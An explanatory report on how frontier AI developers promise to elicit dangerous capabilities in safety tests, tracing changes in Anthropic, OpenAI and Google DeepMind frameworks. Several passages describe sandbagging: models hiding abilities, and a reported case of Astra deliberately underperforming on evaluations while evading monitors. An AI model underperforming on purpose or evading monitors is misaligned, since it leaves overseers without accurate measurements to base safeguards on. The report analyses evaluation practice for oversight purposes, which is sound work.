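# Elicitation effort in frontier AI safety frameworks: what developers promise and what they deliver

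## What elicitation is and why safety frameworks promise it

Elicitation is the work of getting an AI model to show its full ability on a test, by prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Developers find out what a new model can do by setting it tasks, and its score depends on the set-up as well as on the model. A model that fails a hacking exercise when it is allowed only one reply may pass when it can run commands, read the error messages and try again. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measured and what the same model could do with more elicitation.

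This gap matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems without human guidance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most capable general-purpose models have written policies under which the results of such tests determine what protections a model needs. In many of these policies, the developers promise to elicit well. These promises are easy to look up, but it is much harder to establish whether the developers kept them.

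### Frameworks, thresholds and tests

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had one by December 2025. It counted nine policies with capability thresholds and seven that mention elicitation.

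A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. Developers mostly define these levels in words. One of Anthropic's, in the policy that METR reviewed, is the ability to significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for each area of risk, High and Critical. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, given tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems with no human involved. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal.

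When a model crosses a threshold, its developer must meet additional requirements. OpenAI may not release a model at High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At Critical, it must have safeguards while the model is still in development, and must halt further development until it has specified protections that meet the Critical standard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra had met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, the first model the company placed at that level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in its 2025 wording, allowed the company to deploy or store a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and the required safeguards and a follow-up assessment were in place. Anthropic substantially revised the policy in February 2026, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes, but the older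 rule shows the purpose of a threshold test, which is to determine whether the developer can proceed under the first condition or must meet the more demanding second one.

Testers cannot have someone build a weapon to find out whether a model helps, so they use proxy tasks that require the same skills. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe the procedure in four steps. Testers identify how the model could cause harm, design the proxy tasks, and try to get the model to do them. If it can, the developer takes an agreed action, such as withholding the model. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this procedure relies on an assumption developers rarely state, which is that a model probably lacks the dangerous ability if testers cannot get it to do well on the proxy tasks.

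The tests vary widely in cost. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several large developers, describes three approaches. A relative assessment compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of a model that the developer has judged safe. A bottleneck assessment checks whether the model has a particular skill that experts think attackers would fail without, such as troubleshooting in a virology laboratory. A threat simulation has people work through a large part of an attack scenario, some with the model and some without, and measures how much the model helped. Developers tend to use the more expensive methods only when the cheaper ones cannot show that a model is safe.

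### The forms of elicitation

Elicitation takes place in the third of Barnett and Thiergart's steps, the attempt to get the model to do the tasks. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes it as unlocking or enhancing a model's latent abilities after training; UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests models from several developers. The main forms are these:

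- Removing refusals: testers use a helpful-only model, a version that a developer has trained or altered so that it does not turn down harmful requests.
- Fine-tuning: testers train the finished model further on a chosen kind of example, such as following instructions, using tools or solving problems in the area under test.
- Scaffolding: testers surround the model with software (a scaffold) that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act.
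- Prompting: testers reword the instructions, add worked examples or ask the model to reason in writing before it answers.
- Repeated attempts: testers give the model N attempts at a task and count the best one, a method that goes by the name best-of-N.
- More compute per attempt: testers let the model generate much more text, and so reason for longer, before it must commit to an answer.

Part of this work is fixing what METR's (2024) elicitation guidelines call spurious failures, which are unrelated to a model's underlying ability and can be removed with a small fix. For example, the test software may cut off the end of the task instructions, or the model may submit an unchecked answer with most of its text allowance unused. METR advises testers to fix all such failures or count the run as a success. If a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept, the failure is real. Testers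 should try to improve the model on practice tasks, then count any remaining failures as failures. Between these two types are failures that involve trade-offs, where a change that helps on one task hurts on another. For example, checking every step carefully may prevent mistakes but use up the model's allowance. METR calls these recommendations informed guesses because it had not yet run a full evaluation using the method or tested the categories experimentally.

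### Why the effort matters more than in ordinary benchmarking

In ordinary benchmarking, a developer wants a high score and has reason to find the set-up that produces one. A poor set-up makes its product look worse than it is, and rivals or customers may soon find a better one. In a threshold test, the developer has an incentive to score low, because a high score brings new safeguards and perhaps a delay. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that works with governments and developers, warns in *The Evals Gap* (2024) that a company that has to postpone a release by several months might lose investment, and that pressure on the tests will grow as the stakes do. This pressure can affect the result even if the developer doesn't cheat, because it can stop improving the set-up once the score looks reassuring.

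A failed test also supports a weaker inference than a successful one. When a model completes a task, testers know that it can, barring errors such as a solution memorised from its training data, but when it fails, they know only that it failed under that set-up. Apollo Research writes that absence of evidence is not strict evidence of absence, though it concedes in a footnote that it is still some evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard the testers looked. OpenAI could place Astra at Critical without settling what further elicitation might add, since more ability would not have moved it back below the threshold. Further elicitation could, however, overturn a finding that a model falls short of a threshold. Without a promise of serious elicitation, a developer could stay under its own thresholds by testing poorly, and the rest of the framework would never come into force.

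METR's guidelines give three reasons to measure more than the model as it stands. First, a thief who takes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can fine-tune them at leisure, and so can anyone once a developer publishes them. Second, even if the weights are safe, a widely available model has many users who try many prompts. Apollo Research observed in 2024 that users had found jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's refusals, within hours or days of almost every recent release, although the developers had presumably tested for them. Third, outside evaluators worry that someone may have adjusted a model to fail the test's tasks while keeping most of its ability, and active elicitation makes that harder to get away with.

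Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that testers must be better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. This is conceivable while testers have helpful-only models and fine-tuning and the public has only a monitored service. It is no longer conceivable once the weights leak, because attackers then have much the same access as testers. Even without a leak, testers may not match a hostile state. Excessive elicitation, however, can overstate a risk. The Frontier Model Forum favors matching effort to what the relevant adversaries could realistically achieve, given their resources and alternatives. Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker may find it easier to do the work directly than to get it from a model that is no better than the attacker's own experts, though they expect this to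 change as models improve or make attacks much cheaper.

### When a low score rules a model out

Ruling out means concluding from tests that a model is below a capability threshold. Let M be the measured score, T the score that corresponds to the threshold, and g the largest plausible gain from further elicitation. Testers can rule the model out only if

M + g < T

Suppose the threshold is 50 points and the model scores 35. If further elicitation could plausibly add at most 10 points, the sum is 45 and the model is below the threshold. If it could add 20, the sum is 55 and the test has not shown that the model is below the threshold. The two cases differ only in the estimate of how much further elicitation could add. A developer who just compares 35 with 50 is implicitly setting that estimate, g, at zero. A large estimate does not always change the result, since a model that scores 5 stays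 well below the threshold with either value. But UK AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

A sum of 55 does not show that the model is dangerous. The developer can treat the model as having crossed the threshold, which is a precautionary classification, or it can do more work. If a better scaffold lifts the score to 42 and the testers can now argue that further elicitation would add no more than 6 points, the sum is 48, and they have much better grounds than before to conclude that the model is below the threshold. If the new scaffold lifts the score to 52, the model has crossed the threshold.

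This reasoning follows METR (2024). In its example protocol for testing autonomous abilities, a developer adjusts the measured score for further elicitation, and for any planned increase in the model's scale, before comparing it with the threshold. The protocol also accounts for chance, because the same model's scores on the same task can vary widely between runs. If the 95% confidence interval includes the threshold, testers should either repeat the tasks until it no longer does, with a correction for stopping early, or treat the model as above the threshold. In the example above, an interval that reaches up to 41 would undo the reassuring result, because 41 plus 10 is 51.

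The value of g also depends on how the developer plans to release the model. If the company plans to publish the weights, g has to cover all the fine-tuning that outsiders might do. For a monitored chat service, it can be smaller, as long as nobody steals the model. g also grows over time. The Frontier Model Forum notes that prompting strategies and tools often improve quickly after a release, and suggests leaving room for this or giving test results an expiry date. Some testers put the margin into the threshold instead. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a post from the monitoring project AI Lab Watch, recommends thresholds with a safety buffer in case a developer has under-elicited. This has the same effect, as long as the margin isn't counted twice.

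The formula assumes that M and T lie on one scale, but a framework may describe its threshold only in a sentence. Someone then has to decide which score on which tasks amounts to "significant help", and the Frontier Model Forum calls this one of the hardest parts of the work. A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows how to measure g. Apollo Research wrote in 2024 that the field had no principled way to quantify "how hard we tried", and Barnett and Thiergart argue that no amount of testing with present methods can establish an upper bound on a model's abilities. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation techniques, notes that people have often drawn out hidden abilities from models, sometimes long after release.

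Taken strictly, this would mean that no test rules anything out. Barnett and Thiergart do not go that far for human misuse, since g then has to cover only the abilities that people misusing the model could bring out. They see no such limit for a model that acts on its own against its developer's wishes, because it might use abilities that no human tester found. METR's more modest working standard is whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the score. METR asks testers to declare that they know of no easy way to do so, and ideally to have a second team try. This is a sensible substitute for a bound, and an outsider can check it, but it tests g only against what the people who took part could come up with.

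### Evidence about the effort developers make

Most of what outsiders know comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models, which include safety test results. In a system card, a developer may state that testers used a helpful-only model, how many attempts they allowed or what tools they supplied. System cards are the most detailed evidence available, but the companies that write them have an interest in the results. When a developer keeps its scaffold private, the AI Lab Watch post recommends also running the same model with the strongest comparable public scaffold and publishing both scores. Without some such comparison, telling readers that testers used "a scaffold" tells them little about its quality.

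When a system card doesn't mention an elicitation step, it is hard to tell whether testers skipped it. They may have taken the step but thought it not worth writing down, or the company may have wanted to keep it from competitors. A 2024 AI Lab Watch post reported that Anthropic had its models reason step by step in its dangerous-capability tests, an inference from the company's policy, its published test report and conversations with staff. Anthropic then disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, including best-of-N and prompts for step-by-step reasoning. The post had given Anthropic too much credit, but it would also be a mistake to treat every unmentioned step as a lapse.

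An admission like Anthropic's is strong evidence that the shortfall happened, because a company gains little by inventing one. But such admissions are poor evidence of how common shortfalls are, because a developer that looks for its own lapses and publishes them will appear worse than one that does neither. The company also judges for itself how much the lapse mattered. Anthropic said it believed the elicitation gap was small.

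Outside evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI have less reason to flatter a model's developer. METR states on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, which include a Frontier Risk Report published in May 2026. It also states that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which they charge for use. An evaluator can test only the version it receives, and only while it has access. Apollo Research described a small number of evaluators with limited time, and said it could not be sure its published results on OpenAI's o1-preview showed the model's full ability. A low score from an outside evaluator therefore needs its own estimate of g, often a larger one than the developer's.

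Press reports can reveal what a company would not publish, though often through unnamed people whose accounts nobody else can check. More commonly, they repeat the company's announcement. For example, Help Net Security's October 2026 article on GPT-6.1 Terra reports OpenAI's finding that the model meets the Critical threshold and gives prices and benchmark scores in some detail, but does not describe how the testers elicited the model's cybersecurity abilities.

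## What the frameworks say, and how the wording has changed

In their early safety frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each gave a figure for how much training compute could grow before they would test again. Anthropic also gave one for how much further training its testers had to allow for. In later versions the companies dropped most of these figures, and Anthropic and OpenAI instead described an attacker whose efforts the testers should match. Anthropic's July 2026 policy has neither a figure for elicitation nor an attacker to match.

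The wording determines which attackers g, the allowance for further elicitation, has to cover. Anthropic has documented its changes most fully. It has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, with a changelog that gives reasons for many of the revisions.

### Anthropic's first version

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective September 19, 2023, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological material. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model belonged at ASL-3 if it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic counted an ability if the model already had it, or if someone could bring it out with post-training techniques costing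 "less than 1% of the total training cost". These techniques meant the best elicitation methods Anthropic knew of at the time, including fine-tuning, scaffolding, tool use and prompt engineering.

The 1% was therefore part of the definition of a dangerous model. If someone could bring out a dangerous ability for 0.8% of the training cost, the model was at ASL-3, even if Anthropic's testers had spent far less and found nothing. To rule out ASL-3, the testers had to spend close to 1% or argue convincingly about what they would have found if they had. Anthropic's changelog later summarised the rule as "using 1% of compute for elicitation", which sounds more like a spending target. That would be a weaker rule, because a company can meet a spending target with poor methods.

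The definition also covered refusals. Anthropic reasoned that anyone could almost certainly fine-tune away a model's safety training for less than 1% of the cost of training the model, so refusing harmful requests could not keep a model at ASL-2. It warned testers that refusals can cause false negatives, results that wrongly suggest a model lacks an ability, and called for proper effort to avoid them. The higher level also applied if the model was dangerous at any stage of its training, for example after pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data) but before the training that makes it decline harmful requests.

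Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It designed the tests to trigger somewhat below the level of ability that worried it, aiming for a buffer of 6x in effective compute. Because the buffer was larger than the 4x interval, training could continue during testing. Anthropic also promised to do some fine-tuning before each test of a model still in training. It acknowledged that such models might score low because they had not yet been through every stage of training, and said that it might move to full fine-tuning at higher safety levels.

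Anthropic acknowledged in the same document that nobody could put a true upper limit on a generative model's abilities. It therefore wanted its testers to use methods close to the best it had, so as not to underestimate what a thief could get out of a stolen model. If it became apparent that testers had under-elicited a model already on sale, and that the model could pass the tests after all, Anthropic planned to stop deploying it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. No later version has a rule specifically for under-elicitation. In version 2.2, a model that turns out to need stronger safeguards falls under a general rule, which requires Anthropic to take prompt interim measures and, if those fail, withdraw the model.

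### Versions 2.0 to 2.2 and the realistic attacker

Anthropic removed the 1% figure and the 6x buffer in version 2.0, which took effect on October 15, 2024. It instead required testers to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results. It kept the 4x trigger for new tests but lengthened the three-month interval to six months.

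Anthropic gave three reasons for these changes in its changelog. It wrote that specific methods may become outdated as research advances, that the science of evaluations was too immature to predict confidently how large a buffer should be, and that the three-month interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and over work on better methods. In a review of its first year, Anthropic also said that it had lengthened the interval to avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation, and disclosed that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques.

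The explanation for dropping the buffer is convincing, since a company that cannot predict how ability grows with scale cannot honestly say it has left a 6x gap. The explanation for dropping the 1% is weaker. A share of the training cost does not go out of date the way a technique does, because testers can spend it on whatever works best that year, and version 1.0 defined post-training techniques in just that way. The changelog only hints at a better argument, which is that the cost of training a model is a poor guide to how much the people who might misuse it can spend. If training costs keep rising, 1% will eventually exceed what any criminal group could spend, and the tests would no longer represent a realistic attacker.

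Versions 2.1 (March 2025) and 2.2 (May 2025) changed some thresholds and security rules, but Anthropic's changelog records no change to elicitation in either. Version 2.2 contains the attacker standard that applied until February 2026. Its general test was whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Anthropic had to meet four criteria to show this. The one on elicitation required researchers with enough resources to stand in for realistic attackers to try, and fail, to get sufficiently useful results from the model on the relevant tasks.

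Anthropic attached several conditions to this criterion, and they differ in strength:

- Testers should assume that jailbreaks and theft of the weights are possible, and therefore test models without safety training or other mechanisms that could hide an ability.
- Anthropic "will also consider" how much performance could rise with the resources of a realistic attacker, such as scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting.
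- At minimum, Anthropic will do basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and reducing refusals.

The basic fine-tuning is the only specific action that Anthropic had to take every time. The company could satisfy its promise to consider an attacker's scaffolds by writing down a guess about them. An outside reader would also struggle to tell whether it had met the main criterion, because "enough resources" is not quantified and the realistic attacker could be anyone from a lone graduate to an organised criminal group. The footnotes narrow this a little by defining widely accessible methods as those available to a moderately resourced group without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. Anthropic also promised some headroom, in case someone stole the model in the months after testing or modified it through one of the company's own fine-tuning products.

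The other three criteria also bear on elicitation. The first was that Anthropic would explain its evaluation results and check that they reflected the model's abilities and not faults in the test design. This largely overlaps with METR's advice on spurious failures. The second was that it would make informal forecasts of how much elicitation techniques would improve before the next round of tests, and how the model would then perform on the same tasks. These forecasts would estimate part of g, and they are the closest Anthropic came in any version to promising an estimate of g. It added that these were open research questions and that it hoped to make the forecasts more reliable over time. The third, on threat models, required a compelling case that the company had identified the most likely ways a model could cause harm.

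An attacker's resources are a poor benchmark for some of the thresholds. Two thresholds in version 2.2 concerned AI research. A model reached the first if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic, and the second if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic's own staff are best placed to elicit these abilities, because they have the kind of custom infrastructure and confidential information that the definition of widely accessible methods excludes. Read literally, the standard would let testers conclude that a model cannot automate research after testing it with weaker tools than the company's researchers use every day. Barnett and Thiergart's objection about models that act on their own also applies here, since a model working against its developer is not limited to the methods of a moderately resourced group.

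Version 2.2 had a strong rule for doubtful cases. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it, upgrade its safeguards, and test again for the next threshold. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated a long period in which it could neither show that models were close to a threshold nor rule it out. Weak elicitation would still produce a falsely reassuring score, but testers who admitted they had done too little could not use that score to clear the model.

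The testing interval worked differently from the one in version 1.0. Anthropic first made a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through the full set of tests. A model qualified if its effective compute on tasks relevant to the risks had risen fourfold, or if six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic measured the second condition in calendar time because it had no way to measure the improvement itself. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, although the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could still order it. Ideally, the full assessment and the decision that followed would take about a month.

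### The rewrite of 2026

Anthropic replaced this system with version 3.0 on February 24, 2026. The first reason it gave, in a post that day, was that it had found capability levels set in advance to be far more ambiguous than it expected. It gave the example of biology, where its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported an extensive trial in a working laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

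Anthropic also gave political reasons in the post. Governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and Anthropic thought that one company might be unable to put the safeguards for higher levels in place alone. It feared that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

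None of this explains why Anthropic dropped its elicitation criterion. Better elicitation adds little to a biology test that a model already passes, so the example fits a threshold that the company had already stopped trying to rule out. But it was still ruling out AI research thresholds that same month. On February 10, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but warned that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than the company would like. Stronger elicitation could overturn such a finding, and a written elicitation standard would have given readers something to check that judgment against.

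Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework, effective July 8, 2026, has no criterion for elicitation. It does not call for removing refusals, fine-tuning models before testing, supplying scaffolds or matching an attacker's elicitation. The nearest passage is a general principle for the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic promises "significant effort into investigating (for example, via capability evaluations) the case for risk" and similar effort into sharing what it finds. A team could put in that effort with a poor scaffold and still keep the promise.

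Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each release. Each report must document the capability evaluations for every model it covers, their results and any other evidence the company considered. The reports cover all publicly deployed models, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed. These rules set when Anthropic must publish, but no rule comparable to the old 4x trigger sets when it must start testing.

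The rule for doubtful cases is also gone from version 3.4. Under that version, a Risk Report will discuss whether Anthropic believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds. The company considers the threshold for automated research met if it determines that its models could replace its entire staff of research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that AI progress has sped up dramatically for reasons likely to involve automation. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to show that a model was below a threshold, so running too few tests should have led to stronger safeguards. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has to conclude that the threshold has been reached, so running too few tests triggers no change. The part about the pace of progress also depends on the company's observations and expectations about the field as a whole, and a single model's test score adds little to those.

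Anthropic's new policy does give outsiders more to read and some opportunity to criticise it. When a Risk Report covers a model beyond the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must see the report and publish comments. Reviewers, who Anthropic says should know how evaluations can mislead, will assess the rigor of the company's reasoning. They could therefore object to poor elicitation, although the policy gives them no standard for judging it. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, was cautiously favourable in February. It thought being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments that a company would not follow in practice, but noted that the new reports still rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI's argument is a reasonable defence of dropping a promise that Anthropic could not keep, but it is harder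 to apply to basic fine-tuning and the removal of refusals, which the company had described as the least it would do.

Anthropic revised the text four times between April and July 2026. The changes it lists concerned the thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons, the powers of the trust that helps oversee the company, the timing of reports and the rules for omitting information. None of them restored an elicitation standard. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also has no entry on elicitation in its list of changes since the previous report. One limitation it gives is that models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

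### Anthropic's compliance framework

In December 2025 Anthropic published a second framework to comply with SB 53, a California law that took effect on January 1, 2026. The law requires developers of the most powerful models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) says the framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. The framework includes a tiered system for evaluating models against these risks. The announcement does not describe a standard for elicitation. Anthropic presents the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary statement of best practice, which may go beyond what the law requires.

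An elicitation promise would bind Anthropic more firmly in its compliance framework than in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company can rewrite the policy, which is voluntary, whenever its board approves, whereas SB 53, by Anthropic's account, prevents companies from quietly abandoning transparency practices. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic whose complaints the blogger thezvi relays in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls the compliance framework a weaker alternative and objects that it has no binding provisions on models used inside the company.

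### OpenAI

OpenAI's beta Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, committed the company to testing for the worst known case in each area of risk. Testers would try base models with prompts written for the purpose, and would also fine-tune versions for the particular kind of misuse, with no safeguards in place. They would test before, during and after training, often enough to catch any significant change in ability. They would also test whenever effective compute had more than doubled or there had been a major algorithmic breakthrough. The compute trigger was stricter than Anthropic's, which was a fourfold increase.

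OpenAI rewrote the passage on elicitation in April 2025. Tests should now approximate the full capability that the attacker in a given threat model could extract from the version OpenAI plans to release. Testers use the most capable settings, a version of the model with a negligible refusal rate, and the best available scaffolds. They adjust the rest of their effort to the access attackers are likely to have. OpenAI gives the example of fine-tuning the model if it plans to release the weights.

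This standard is clearer than the 2023 one on refusals and scaffolds but narrower on fine-tuning. OpenAI had promised fine-tuning for every area of risk, and now it depends on how the company releases the model. The change is sensible if attackers can reach the model only through OpenAI's service, where the company can control fine-tuning. But the new standard offers little protection if someone steals the weights, which Anthropic told testers to assume in version 2.2. OpenAI would presumably answer that preventing theft is the job of its security measures, but then a finding that a model is below a threshold depends on those measures working.

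In 2025, OpenAI also added a warning that any single round of elicitation gives a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, because scaffolds and elicitation methods keep improving. It says that it takes this uncertainty into account. In the formula's terms, OpenAI accepts that M understates the model's ability and that g is above zero. It does not say how testers should estimate g, or how large g would have to be to stop them from ruling a model out.

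The same revision removed the doubling trigger. OpenAI now applies the framework to every frontier model it plans to release, to agents that substantially extend what its systems can do, and to significant changes in how it offers an existing model. It explained that models were improving quickly without major new training runs, and that it had built a growing set of automated tests to keep up. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes the framework as a combination of large-scale automated evaluations and deeper assessments by experts and outside researchers. A trigger based on compute would miss many of the improvements OpenAI had in mind, so the company had a good reason to replace it. The new trigger leaves more to OpenAI's judgment, because the company has to decide which changes are significant.

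### Google DeepMind

In its first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, Google DeepMind said it aimed to test its models after every 6x increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It planned early warning tests that would leave a safety buffer below each Critical Capability Level, its name for a capability threshold, but did not say how large the buffer would be. On elicitation, it said only that it was working to equip models with suitable scaffolding and other additions, so that its tests would cover the systems people were likely to build with them.

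Google DeepMind revised its framework in February and September 2025. The February version kept the aim of supplying scaffolds but replaced the 6x and three-month figures with more general language about regular testing, and the September version did not restore them. Google DeepMind therefore moved away from numbers, as OpenAI did, but without adding a more detailed account of elicitation. Its aim is broader than Anthropic's or OpenAI's in that it covers the systems people will build with a model, whether or not those people are attackers. It is much vaguer in other respects, since it does not mention a version of the model without refusals or specify an amount of effort.

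### Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA

Microsoft comes closest to Anthropic's attacker standard. In its February 2025 framework, it promises concerted efforts at elicitation, including fine-tuning a model for the ability under test and connecting it to the tools that help it most. Testers are to extrapolate from their own resources to those of the relevant attackers. Microsoft also reassesses models at least every six months to account for improvements made after training. Meta says more briefly that it aims to prepare the version it tests to reflect the tools and scaffolds a particular attacker might use. Amazon aims to evaluate the outer bounds of its models' abilities, though nobody knows how to establish such bounds.

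xAI and NVIDIA make no comparable promise. Of the twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025, it found elicitation in those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42, an Emirati technology company. It did not find it in those of xAI, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere. METR was recording whether a policy addresses the subject at all, so Google DeepMind's brief aim counts the same as OpenAI's detailed passage.

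METR also found conditions for halting deployment in the policies of xAI and Naver, and conditions for halting development in those of NVIDIA and Magic. These four companies have said when they would stop, but have not promised to look hard for the abilities that would make them stop. An elicitation promise does not guarantee good testing, and a company without one may still test well, but outsiders cannot hold that company to a commitment it has not made.

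METR made its count before Anthropic rewrote its policy, when version 2.2, with its explicit criterion, was still in force. Version 3.4 would probably not qualify on the same measure. If so, Anthropic has left the group of companies that make elicitation promises, where its promises were once the most specific.

### The promises side by side

The table covers the three developers whose wording has changed most. "Number" means the framework contains a promise with a figure, "general aim" means it contains a promise without one, and "absent" means it contains no such promise.

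| Framework | Refusals removed | Fine-tuning | Scaffolds | Compute budget | Test interval | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 (September 2023) | General aim | General aim | General aim | Number: abilities within reach for under 1% of training cost | Number: 4x effective compute, 3 months | General aim: any stage of training |
| Anthropic 2.2 (May 2025) | General aim | General aim, with a basic minimum | General aim: consider what attackers could use | General aim: enough to represent realistic attackers | Number: 4x effective compute, 6 months | General aim: a model without safety training |
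| Anthropic 3.4 (July 2026) | Absent | Absent | Absent | General aim: "significant effort" | Absent for tests; reports every 3 to 6 months | General aim: deployed models and some internal ones |
| OpenAI (December 2023) | General aim | General aim: for each kind of misuse | Absent | Absent | Number: 2x effective compute | General aim: before, during and after training |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | General aim: negligible refusals | General aim: where attackers could do it | General aim: the best available | General aim: match the attacker | General aim: new models and significant changes | General aim: the version planned for release |
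| Google DeepMind (May 2024) | Absent | Absent | General aim | Absent | Number: 6x effective compute, 3 months | Absent |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Absent | Absent | General aim | Absent | General aim: regular tests | Absent |

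## Fine-tuning and removing refusals before testing

Developers usually remove refusals and fine-tune for a task in the same way, by training a finished model further, so accounts of elicitation often don't distinguish between them. To remove refusals, a developer trains the model to answer requests it would otherwise decline. To fine-tune it for a task, the developer trains it on problems from the dangerous area to improve its answers. A developer can do either without the other, and each covers a different part of g, the allowance for further elicitation.

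### What each step can reveal

Removing refusals reveals what a model can do but declines to do. When a model refuses a question about a virus, the test normally counts the refusal as a wrong answer, even if the model knows the right one. A helpful-only version will answer the question, but it is unlikely to do better on questions that the original model tried and got wrong.

Task fine-tuning can improve those answers. A model may have learned the relevant facts in training but had little practice applying them, for example in working out why an experiment failed. Fine-tuning can also recover an ability that a model holds back without openly refusing. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers hid abilities in models, and on a code-writing task only fine-tuning restored them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), when OpenAI pushed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could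 deliberately underperform in evaluations without them catching it. Removing refusals would not necessarily fix this, because the model gives wrong answers on purpose rather than refusing.

A model fine-tuned on ordinary laboratory problems may still refuse those that resemble weapons work, so testers who fine-tune without removing refusals can also get a misleadingly low score. Fine-tuning may also teach a model new abilities instead of bringing out existing ones. For a threshold decision, this matters only if attackers could not do the same training, since the ability is equally dangerous either way.

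If a model answers a share c of the questions correctly and refuses a share r, removing refusals can raise its score to at most c + r, as long as the extra training doesn't change its other answers. On ProtocolQA Open-Ended, a test of 108 questions about mistakes in laboratory protocols, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 41.36%, or 45.37% if every refusal counts as correct. Even the higher figure is below 54%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, so refusals alone cannot explain why Astra fell short. OpenAI uses 54% as its indicative threshold, a score suggesting that a model may have reached the capability threshold. The c + r limit doesn't apply to task fine-tuning, which might also improve the answers to the other 54.63% of the questions. A further 8.63 points would bring Astra up to the threshold.

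### How developers reported refusals in early 2025

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, reviewed what the main developers published about refusals. They argue that developers need to test models both before and after adding safety measures such as refusal training and filters. Testing the pre-mitigation model, which refuses nothing, estimates how much harm someone could do after getting round the safeguards. Testing the post-mitigation model, which is the one users get, shows whether the safeguards work. A knowledgeable model that refuses reliably may be safe behind a monitored service but unsafe to publish as open weights. A model with little knowledge that rarely refuses may be harmless, but its low refusal rate suggests that the developer's safeguards will not be good enough for a more capable successor.

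At that time, few companies published scores both with and without safety measures. OpenAI did so for its o1 model. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version of Claude 3 and 3.5 for its weapons tests but did not say how often that version still refused, and it reported no results for the version on sale. Google tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous abilities only with its safeguards in place. It noted that refusals had become more frequent but gave no rate. Its cloud service let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 with no restrictions on the training data, which, Bowen and colleagues point out, made the safeguards trivial to remove. Meta said in one sentence that it had found no meaningful benefit to malicious actors from Llama 3.1. In its cybersecurity tests "without guardrails", the models kept refusing. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model included no safety evaluation.

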